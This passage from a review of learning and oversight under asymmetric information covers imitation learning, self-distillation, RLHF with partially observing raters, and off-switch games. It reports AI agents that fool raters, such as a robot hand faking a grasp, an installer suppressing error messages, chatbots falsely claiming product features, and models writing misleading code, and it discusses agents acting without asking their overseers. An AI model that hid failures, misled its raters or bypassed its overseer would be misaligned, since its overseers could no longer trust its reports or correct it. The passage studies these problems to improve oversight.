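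When the agent chooses repeatedly, this error can outweigh real evidence. In another example from the paper, the best of five levers pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an agent with no idea which lever is best pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

- Winning nothing is a third as likely if lever 3 is the best as if another lever is (0.25 against 0.75).
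- If the *expert* had pulled lever 3, that would be six times as likely if lever 3 were the best (0.6 against 0.1).

An agent that pulls lever 3, fails, and treats the pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that lever 3 is best by 6 for the pull and by 1/3 for the failure. The odds double, so its estimate of the probability rises from 20 to 33 per cent. The pull was only the agent's guess and should not affect the estimate, while the failure should lower it to about 8 per cent. In three sample runs, two of the agents that made this error mostly repeated a wrong lever. Swamy and colleagues cite similar behaviour in driving systems, which kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration command.

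One remedy is for the agent to act during training while the expert says what she would have done at each point. She has to be available throughout and know the hidden fact every time. Ortega and colleagues explain that old recordings can't generally replace her, because they don't show what she would have done after the agent made a mistake. Swamy and colleagues show that an agent can also avoid the problem by practising in the environment and comparing its behaviour with the expert's, but this requires somewhere safe to practise.

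### When only the recording lacks the fact

The sensors that record a teacher may differ from both the teacher's own sensors and the agent's. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, give the example of drones that film motorway traffic but don't capture indicator lights. In their simplified case, a driver brakes whenever the car ahead signals and pulls out. An agent trained to imitate the driver from the footage brakes at random, which leads to crashes.

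The footage can also mislead an agent about cause and effect. The car ahead never pulls out while the driver behind is accelerating, so the agent may conclude that accelerating keeps the other car in its lane. In fact, the indicator explains what both cars do.

If developers know how the recording sensors respond in each state, they can use a system of equations to recover the driver's rule, or at least narrow it down. But the agent can follow that rule exactly only if it can see indicator lights on the road. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) instead uses earlier steps in each recording to separate the effects of hidden causes. This method did better than earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

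### Grading the agent instead of showing it what to do

A teacher who sees the traffic light can grade the agent's choices instead of demonstrating her own. Using the penalties above, driving on gets −100 at a red light and 0 at a green one, or −30 on average. Stopping gets −0.7 on average. The agent can't tell which grade to expect at a particular light, but it learns from the average grades that stopping is better. It would not learn a sensible policy by averaging the driver's actions.

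In *asymmetric actor-critic* methods, a critic with extra information scores the actions of an agent that lacks it during training. The scores have to reflect what will happen if the agent keeps acting on only what it can see. A critic that assumed the agent would soon see everything would give it no reason to ask for information. According to *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), these methods take more computation than imitation but are necessary for some tasks in which the agent has to gather information.

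Weihs and colleagues combine imitation with reward. Their method trains an extra copy of the agent purely by imitation and measures how far its actions are from the teacher's. If that distance is $d$, imitation gets a weight of $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and learning from reward gets the rest. In the task with the doors, the method earned the full reward of 1, compared with −0.59 for imitation and 0 for reward alone. In a simulated navigation task, it reached the goal 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for imitation and 79.0 per cent for reward alone. In a task that involved finding an object, however, reward alone eventually succeeded slightly more often. The method also needs a measurable reward and a setting where the agent can make mistakes.

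*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions an expert must meet for an agent to learn its own best policy from the expert's advice alone. When the expert doesn't meet them, the paper's method also uses rewards from the environment.

If the teacher is another AI system, developers can change the teacher instead. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) penalises a teacher for actions that its student can't reproduce. A teacher trained this way to drive might learn to slow down at every light. The penalty makes the teacher easier to copy but somewhat worse at the task, and the method doesn't work if the teacher's behaviour is fixed, as it is in recordings of a person.

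A better-informed teacher is most useful when the agent's own inputs almost determine the state. The agent then mainly has to learn to interpret what it already receives, so it lacks capability more than information. Song and colleagues trained simulated walking robots to act on recent camera images by imitating a teacher that received the robot's exact position and movement. Imitation is generally faster and more stable than learning without the teacher's extra information, but it became less competitive as the researchers added random noise to the robots' motors, which makes the state harder to infer.

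### Language models whose teacher has the answer

Some recent training methods for language models use the same model as both teacher and student. Both receive a maths problem, but only the teacher receives a worked solution. The student writes an attempt, and training moves its prediction of each next word towards the teacher's. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves that the student's best response is again an average, this time over the solutions the teacher might have been given.

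The researchers cut off students' attempts partway and let the teacher or the student finish them. With the smallest model, the teacher reached the right answer 77 per cent of the time and the student 37 per cent when the original attempt had failed. When it had succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent. The teacher's advantage therefore came mostly from attempts where it relied on the solution, and the standard method trained mostly on such attempts. The researchers' alternative trains mainly on attempts that reached the right answer.

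| Size of model (parameters) | Teacher's advantage on failed attempts | Gain from the standard method | Gain from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 40 points | 3.05 points | 3.64 points |
| 4 billion | 17 points | 1.98 points | 3.84 points |
| 8 billion | not reported | 0.14 points | 3.19 points |

The gains are averages over three mathematics competitions. The alternative needs several attempts at each problem and a way to check final answers. It also changes what the teacher receives, so the choice of attempts may not explain all of the difference.

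In principle, the student could derive a worked solution from the problem, whereas it would have to see a traffic light to know its colour. This may be why the teacher's advantage was smaller with the larger model. The effect also depends on what the teacher receives. *DOPD* (2026) found that giving the teacher high-level hints improved students' scores by 8.3 and 10.4 points in two comparisons, while giving it only final answers led to lower scores than giving it no extra information. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), giving the teacher extra information reduced the performance of models trained to reason at length by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, though it helped models trained to follow instructions. The review suggests that a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating, and the student may then lose a useful habit of checking.

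*PAST* (2026) shows that a student can learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds, if the teacher sees something the student doesn't. Suppose the task is to write ten digits, each 0 or 1, that are all the same. The teacher receives a random digit that the student can't see and repeats it, so it always succeeds. Whatever the student has written so far, the teacher's next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A student that starts by guessing at random therefore keeps guessing, and succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, even though always writing 0 would succeed every time.

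*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more promising arrangement, in which the teacher receives a short passage containing the evidence and the student receives the whole document. The student has the same evidence but must learn to find it. This training improved the student's performance on long documents but slightly worsened it on some shorter tasks.

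### Preferences that depend on missing context

Developers also train language models on people's choices between two answers. They usually fit a score to each answer so that the difference in scores matches how often one beats the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose raters choose between two drugs and can see each patient's allergies, but the model can't. Drug A is slightly better than drug B for 70 per cent of patients and dangerous for the other 30 per cent, who are allergic to it. The raters' choices show which drug is better for each patient, but not by how much. They choose A 70 per cent of the time, so its score is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, and a model trained to maximise the score will recommend A to everyone. If A is worth 1 more than B for most patients and 50 less for those with the allergy, that policy is 14.3 worse per patient, on average,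 than always recommending B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls this problem *hidden context*. It proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range can indicate missing context, and developers can then favour answers that are acceptable even in bad cases. The paper does not establish when these estimates are accurate, and even a perfect estimate would not identify the patients with the allergy. Hidden context also affects newer data. For example, Shi and colleagues (2026) used preferred replies without the earlier parts of the conversations.

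### Facts the model doesn't know

A model can learn a lasting fact from training, but not the colour of the next traffic light. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested how well this works by varying the share of training examples that contained facts new to a model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those that fitted what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to make false statements rose linearly.

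Later work suggests reasons for this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes one study in which models responded to unfamiliar questions the way they had been trained to respond to unfamiliar facts. If the training examples give confident answers, the model may learn to answer confidently without knowing. Examples with the answer "I don't know" might teach it to admit ignorance instead. In another study, newly learned names became more likely to appear even in unrelated contexts. Most of this research concerns questions that models answer from memory, so the risk may be smaller if the model can read the fact in a document when it answers.

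### What teaching can't supply

In the hospital case, the agent knows about drug interactions and the nurse can see rashes. Suppose the agent imitates past decisions that used both kinds of information. In those decisions, 90 per cent of patients without an interaction received the drug. Because the imitating agent cannot see rashes, it gives the drug to a random 90 per cent of these patients, for an expected value of 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = 3.6. An agent that learned from outcomes would give it to all of them, for an expected value of 4.0.

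The nurse's knowledge can help the agent reach 4.0, because training can teach it how common rashes are and how much the drug harms patients who have one. But no training method can raise that to 7.2 unless the agent receives, before it decides, information about whether this patient has a rash, such as a photograph or a message from the nurse.

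## What happens when the agent sees more than the people who rate it?

Developers also train agents on the judgements of people who see less than the agent does. The agent may then learn to do what looks good to these raters instead of what is good.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The agent learned to put the robot's hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. This fooled the raters, who saw only the camera's view. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

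### Training on what raters believe

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what this kind of training, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), leads to when raters see only part of what happens. In their model, the agent observes the full state. Let $s$ be everything that happens during a task, and let the *return* $G(s)$ be what it is really worth. A rater receives only the observations $O(s)$, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability she then gives to each possible course of events $s'$. She scores the task by its *believed return*, the average over everything she thinks may have happened:

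$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a hand in front of the object is worth 0, and raters who see either one think it is a real grasp with probability 0.9. Both then have a believed return of 0.9, so the agent has no reason to learn the real grasp, which is harder.

Developers usually fit scores to raters' choices as if the raters had seen everything. With enough data, they end up with the believed return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, and mistake it for the true return, $G$. The agent then learns the policy with the highest average believed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, but another policy may have a higher average true return, $J$.

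Raters who observed nothing could still give correct feedback on average if they knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. Real raters don't know the policy, which keeps changing during training.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Raters can be wrong about a task in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* $E^+$ and the *underestimation error* $E^-$ as

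$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for the average errors when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Two kinds of bad behaviour can then be defined by comparison with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that raters overestimate the agent more than they would under the reference policy, and that its believed return is higher.
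- *Overjustification* means that raters underestimate the agent less than they would under the reference policy, but that its true return is lower.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification leaves raters better informed in one respect, but providing that information can do more harm than good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

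Their main theorem concerns a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that has the highest possible believed return but not the highest true return, and a policy $\pi^*$ for which the reverse holds. If each state always produces the same observation, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The reasoning is short:

1. For any policy, the believed return exceeds the true return by the average overestimation minus the average underestimation: $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$.
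2. Compared with $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so this difference is larger.
3. The difference can grow only if $\bar E^+$ is higher or $\bar E^-$ is lower.
4. A higher $\bar E^+$ with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation. A lower $\bar E^-$ with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

The theorem shows that developers can't avoid both problems just by switching to another training method that maximizes the same believed return. It doesn't show how much harm follows, or whether training in practice gets close to the policy with the highest believed return.

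### An installation that fails out of sight

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA. Raters see only a log of the messages the commands produce. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, or add an instruction that suppresses error messages.

Installing the drivers is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. The penalty for a failed CUDA installation is 5, plus 1 more if the agent hides the failure. (The paper allows any penalty for hiding, but 1 matches its reported results.) After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

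Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and raters who see the short log think there is a 50 per cent chance that it hides a failure. A success is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so they score the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A visible failure scores −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the agent's rating by 2 points but lowers the true return by 1 point, from −4 to −5.

In the table's second case, CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and raters are 90 per cent sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

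| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Believed return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Believed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If raters think a hidden failure is 50 per cent likely, training selects the policy that hides errors, which they overestimate by 1.5 on average. This is a case of deceptive inflation. A policy that shows errors would score better only if raters were more than 83 per cent sure of a hidden failure.

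But more suspicion doesn't always help. In the second case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because installing CUDA will probably fail. Raters would take the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so training instead favors trying to install CUDA in full view. This is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse result to show raters that it has nothing to hide.

In another of the paper's examples, the log shows no output when a package installs successfully. If raters readily assume that no output means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, because they will credit it anyway. If they don't, the agent learns to print a long report, even though raters would prefer not to read one.

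### When the feedback still shows what people want

Developers could do better if they knew what raters believe happened when they see each log. Each score would then be an average of the unknown returns with known weights, so the feedback would give a set of equations for those returns. Lang and colleagues work out when these equations have a single solution, apart from a constant added to every return, which doesn't change the best policy.

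Let $\mathbf B$ be the matrix of raters' beliefs, and let $\mathbf\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns the rewards for individual states into returns. Feedback determines the return exactly when

$$\ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf\Gamma = \{0\}.$$

Any change to the rewards that alters the true returns must also alter at least one believed return. Any changes that violate this condition make up the *ambiguity*, which more feedback of the same kind can't remove.

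The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Both versions are actually worth 11, including the drivers. But raters who consider them equally likely would give the same feedback if the normal version were worth 1 and the version with suppressed errors were worth 21. An agent trained on those values would suppress errors, even if the developers had modelled the raters' beliefs correctly. The example with the silent log has no ambiguity, so developers can recover the correct return.

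The researchers tested this on simulated raters in four cases. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four, and training that took account of the raters' beliefs chose the right one in three. In the CUDA case with 50 per cent suspicion, it chose a policy that hid errors. The researchers attributed its correct choice in the case with 90 per cent suspicion to luck, because their theory predicts an ambiguity there too.

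If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about raters' beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the return, though this guarantee weakens as the equations come closer to having more than one solution. The harder problem is finding out what raters believe, because nobody who reads a thousand-line log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it.

### Modelling what raters notice

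*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) relaxes this requirement in two ways. The raters have beliefs only about *features*, such as whether a piece of code is valid, and the developers' model of those beliefs doesn't have to be exact.

In one of the paper's examples, raters judge code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vulnerability lowers the score by 10 and validity raises it by 4. A rater who misses the vulnerability in a valid block of code gives it a score of 4.

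- If the developers assume that she noticed the vulnerability, and they know from other blocks that validity is worth 4, they will conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm.
- If they know that she missed it, they will conclude that her score contains no information about vulnerabilities. Her feedback would then fit any value for them, even a positive one.
- If she also rates a valid block in which she does notice a vulnerability, she gives it −6. The difference between the two scores shows that a vulnerability costs 10.

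Raters therefore have to catch only some of the vulnerabilities, but the developers have to know which ones the raters missed. More generally, there is no ambiguity if the true features of everything the agent might do are weighted sums of the features that raters believe they saw.

The developers' model also doesn't need to use the same features as the rater. It is enough for the model to leave no ambiguity of its own and to *cover* the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can. A broader model is more likely to cover the rater's beliefs, but it may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI systems. They haven't tested this, and their main analysis assumes that raters can state exact scores.

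### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to let raters see the outcome before they give a score. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features but the shopper could not, so a shopper who needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution had to ask the chatbot.

The researchers compared two training methods. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the alternative, the rater judged it after a simulator showed whether the chosen product met the shopper's needs. A language model served as the rater in both, so the training used no human feedback.

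When a chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value to shoppers fell. In one example, it falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the products did.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and chose whether to buy. The value of the choice was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

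| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

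The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to help. A rater who predicts the outcome herself may rely on what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot can raise its score by making her too optimistic. A simulator that never sees the conversation can also be wrong, but the chatbot can't mislead it to get a higher score.

Hindsight still gives raters only a partial view. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they would not have discovered that a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when an action has complicated long-term effects. For example, a shopper finds out a television's resolution when she turns it on, but a company may not learn of a vulnerability in its code for years.

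### Does training on approval make people worse judges?

The best-known experiment on this question is now in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that a model gave before and after it was trained. For questions about a long passage, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the model arguing for one of them. For programming problems, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

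The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on judgements of similar answers and once on general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
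| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The trained reading models made up more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests people tried but failed others.

The raters had access to the whole passage or program, so they differed from the agent mostly in capability, not in information. But nobody can read several thousand words carefully in three minutes, and a few tests show only a small part of what a program does. A shortage of time can therefore have much the same effect as a missing sensor. The programming model's reward was also incomplete by design, since a program earned it by passing the two easiest tests.

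In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and especially easy for the model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They say their evidence is not comprehensive, so the other two results are in doubt but not refuted.

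The theorem is about the policy with the highest believed return, so the dispute doesn't affect it. But the dispute does affect how confident we can be that ordinary training gets close enough to that policy to mislead people. The shopping experiment suggests this can happen, but it used small models, a simulated rater and a task where the chatbot had an obvious opportunity to mislead.

### What better-equipped raters cost

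Showing raters more is an obvious fix. If they saw and understood everything, believed and true returns would be the same, and neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification could occur. Adding white lines to the robot's scene was a simple way to do this. But somebody had to notice the problem first, and in that case it was easy to spot once they looked.

The price of human judgements rises quickly when raters need more time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which introduced the method behind the robot experiment, reports that 5,000 judgements took about 5 hours and would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. The programming students in Wen and colleagues' experiment had ten minutes for each program and earned up to $9 per program. At that rate, 5,000 judgements would take more than 800 hours and cost as much as $45,000. Even before the disputed training,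 these students accepted about 30 per cent of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues consider expert judgements without a time limit too expensive for large-scale training.

A cheaper option is to give raters the full view only some of the time. In the CUDA case with 50 per cent suspicion, suppose raters see everything in a share $a$ of cases and only the log in the rest, and training in effect averages their scores. A hidden failure scores −5 with the full view and −2 with the log, so its average is

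$$-5a - 2(1-a) = -2 - 3a.$$

This is worse than the −4 for a visible failure only if $a$ is above two-thirds. A few full inspections mixed in with the other ratings would therefore not stop the agent from hiding errors. They would be more useful if developers kept them separate and used them to learn what raters get wrong when they see only the log. Developers need that information to model the raters' beliefs.

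Raters could also ask the agent what happened. Lang and colleagues point out that this would bring the raters closer to a full view, but that nobody yet knows how to ensure an AI system's answers reflect what it has observed.

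## When should an agent act, ask or defer if each side knows something the other does not?

Raters judge an agent's work after it is done, but an overseer can also step in before the agent acts, if it gives her the chance. Whether the agent should give her that chance depends on whose information could change the decision, the downsides of asking, and what she would conclude from being asked.

### The off-switch game

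In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published a simple model of this choice, the *off-switch game*. An AI agent that helps a person can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on preferences that only she knows. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6, because she will allow the action only if it is worth 10. As long as the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is its best choice, and it has no reason to disable its off switch.

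This result assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Garber and colleagues drop that assumption in their partially observable version of the game, where each party receives its own observation of the state. An agent that acts at once in this version bypasses someone who may lack a fact that the agent has.

In the file-deletion example, the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent knows whether a piece of code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

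| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the code type. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1. The other policies compare as follows, if she responds to each as well as she can:

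| What the agent does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always runs the code | 0.5 |
| Runs modern code, waits with legacy code | 0.75 |
| Always waits | 1 |
| Runs legacy code, waits with modern code | 1.75 |

The best policy is to run legacy code without asking. The extra 0.75 comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth 3 and occurs a quarter of the time. When the agent waits, the person blocks this code because it might be modern code that would crash her computer. The agent doesn't know her version, but it knows that legacy code can do little harm.

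### Letting the better-informed party decide

If one party's observations add nothing about the state to what the other party observes, they are redundant, and the other party can make the decision. The agent can always wait when its own observations are redundant, because the person can choose at least as well as it could, and it never needs to wait when the person's observations are redundant. This holds even if the better-informed party doesn't know the whole state. The original game is a special case in which the agent has no private information.

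Communication can make observations redundant. If the person tells the agent which version she has, the agent knows both facts and can earn 2, the maximum. So the agent should ask "Which version are you running?" rather than "Shall I run this?", because the second question gets only a yes or no from someone who knows half the facts.

The agent could instead tell her the code type and let her decide, which also earns 2. This is better for anyone who wants agents to defer to people, because it leaves the decision with the person without lowering the payoff. It works only if the agent can convey everything relevant that it observed. Garber and colleagues show that when the set of messages is limited, adding a single message can change an agent from always waiting to almost never waiting.

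### Why a better-informed person may be asked less often

More information never lowers the best payoff the two parties can achieve, because whoever receives it can ignore it and act as before. But Garber and colleagues use another version of the file-deletion example to show that an agent should not always defer more to a better-informed person.

There are now three equally likely system versions and two equally likely types of code. Type A suits versions 1.0 and 2.0, and type B suits 1.1 and 2.0.

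| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only the first digit of the version number, and then that she sees all of it. The average payoffs of the two relevant policies are:

| What the agent does | She sees the first digit | She sees the full number |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 1 | 7/6 |
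| Runs type A, waits with type B | 5/6 | 4/3 |

When the person can see the full version number, both policies improve, but waiting only with type B improves more and becomes the best policy. This is because she gives one answer for each version she can recognise. If the agent always waits, her answer on version 1.0 has to cover both types of code, so she blocks type A, which would have been worth 1, to avoid the −5 from type B. If the agent waits only with type B, she knows which type she is deciding about, so she can block it on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1, which she could not do when the two versions looked the same.

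Waiting therefore also gives the person information. If the agent waits only when the code is type B, the person can infer the type from the wait. A change in what either party observes can change which information is most useful to convey, so the best policy may involve more waiting or less. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which an agent with less information defers less.

However, people may miss what the agent's waiting implies. In experiments, people who can't coordinate beforehand often think only a step or two ahead about what others will do. If a person ignores the implication, better information can even lower the payoff.

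Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent runs routine code itself and asks a person only about risky code. Routine code is worth +10 on live server 1, +2 on live server 2 and +2 on a test server, while risky code is worth −6, −12 and +4 respectively. All six cases are equally likely. If the person can tell only whether a server is live, she sees that the average over all code on live servers is negative, so she correctly blocks the risky code there. If she can also tell the two live servers apart, she sees that code on server 1 is worth +2 on average and approves it. This is a mistake, because the agent asks her only about risky code, which is worth −6 on that server. If the agent can predict this mistake, it does best to neither run risky code nor ask about it, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.33.

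### What the off-switch results assume

The results depend on several assumptions:

- *The two parties have the same goal.* The case for running legacy code without permission fails if the agent might want something else, because the person can't tell helpful bypassing from harmful bypassing. The payoff may also leave out things she cares about, such as keeping control.
- *Both are rational and know the rules of the game.* Each has to know how the other will respond to every observation. Finding the best pair of policies is also computationally hard in general.
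- *Asking is free.* In the first file-deletion example, waiting with modern code is worth 2.5 on average, while running it unasked and discarding it are both worth 0. The agent should therefore stop asking if a question costs more than 2.5.
- *They interact only once.* Neither can learn from earlier mistakes or build up a reputation for asking only when it matters.

Garber and colleagues do not establish how often cases like their examples arise in practice. The examples show that giving the person more information does not always make the agent defer more, but they do not show that it usually makes the agent defer less.

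### A robot that doesn't ask because nobody would listen

Tong adds a penalty for asking and a person who may not treat a request as a warning. In the warehouse case described earlier, only the robot can detect whether the shelf bracket is damaged, and only the operator knows how she values the possible outcomes of the grasp.

If the bracket is damaged, there is a 70 per cent chance that the stack topples, which is worth −1,000 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that the item drops, worth −700. Otherwise the pick looks normal and is worth 0. If the bracket is sound, there is an 80 per cent chance of a fast pick worth +500 and a 15 per cent chance of a slightly misaligned one worth +200. The average payoffs are

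$$0.7(-1000)+0.2(-700)=-840 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8(500)+0.15(200)=+430.$$

The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the bracket is damaged, so she expects the grasp to have a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Asking her lowers the payoff by 100, and stopping the robot does not lower it further.

Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is damaged. If the operator would infer nothing from being asked, she would still expect +49 and let it proceed. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing else, so the robot doesn't ask. The stack then probably topples, even though the robot and the operator have the same goal and together have all the information they need.

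Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. A request then tells the operator that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot isn't certain that she will. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is someone who values speed so highly that she would accept the grasp anyway. Compared with never asking, the average gain per proposal is

$$0.30 \times (0.5 \times 840 - 100) = 96.$$

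For an operator who does mind about accidents, as this one does, the gain is 0.30 × (840 − 100) = 222.

If the operator would heed a request, the robot should ask about a damaged bracket whenever the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent, however common damaged brackets are. But if she ignores what a request implies, she will step in only when damage is common enough to worry her anyway, which here means a rate above 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent. The avoidable accidents therefore happen with robots whose proposals are usually safe, because the operator has good reason to trust them.

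### What makes a request credible

A request is credible if the agent is much more likely to make it when something is wrong, and the overseer knows this. Tong suggests designing interfaces so that requests are rare enough to be informative. In the warehouse example, suppose the robot always asks about a damaged bracket but sometimes also asks about a sound one. Requests about sound brackets must be rare enough that a request raises the probability of damage above 34 per cent, the threshold above which the operator should stop the grasp.

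| Share of proposals with a damaged bracket | Highest share of safe proposals the robot can ask about |
|---|---|
| 30% | 84% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 2% |

In Tong's own case, the operator is already so close to stepping in that a question would persuade her to do so even if the robot asked about most safe grasps. But if one proposal in a hundred is dangerous, a robot that asks about more than 2 per cent of the safe ones gives her good reason to approve the proposals it asks about. An agent that asks permission for everything can therefore leave its overseer no better informed than one that never asks. The agent could still ask about ordinary matters if it marked routine questions and warnings differently, so that a warning kept its meaning.

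An operator can also learn from accidents. Tong assumes that the hazard persists from one proposal to the next. In the warehouse, each hazardous grasp has a 90 per cent chance of causing a visible accident that never happens with a sound bracket, so the operator would usually recognise the hazard after one attempt. Learning takes much longer when the signs are ambiguous. Suppose visible incidents follow 10 per cent of hazardous actions and 1 per cent of safe ones, and she initially thinks a hazard is 5 per cent likely. By Tong's formula, it takes between 16 and 32 hazardous actions on average to raise her estimate above 34 per cent.

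The robot can shorten this by asking even when it expects the operator to ignore it, provided she remembers the request and takes it into account next time. It then gives up 100 now so that she will heed it later. Tong shows that this beats never asking unless the robot puts little weight on the future or thinks she probably doesn't mind accidents. The analysis does not establish the best policy over many rounds, and the paper tests none of this on real operators. The results also assume that the robot and the operator share goals, whereas a robot whose owner rewarded it for speed might have reason not to warn anyone.

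### A driverless car that asked

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in which a machine asked a person a question and acted on a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

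The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or reported what the worker could see. The images may have been too poor to show the signals, or the worker may have answered too quickly and misread clear ones. A better video feed would help only in the first case.

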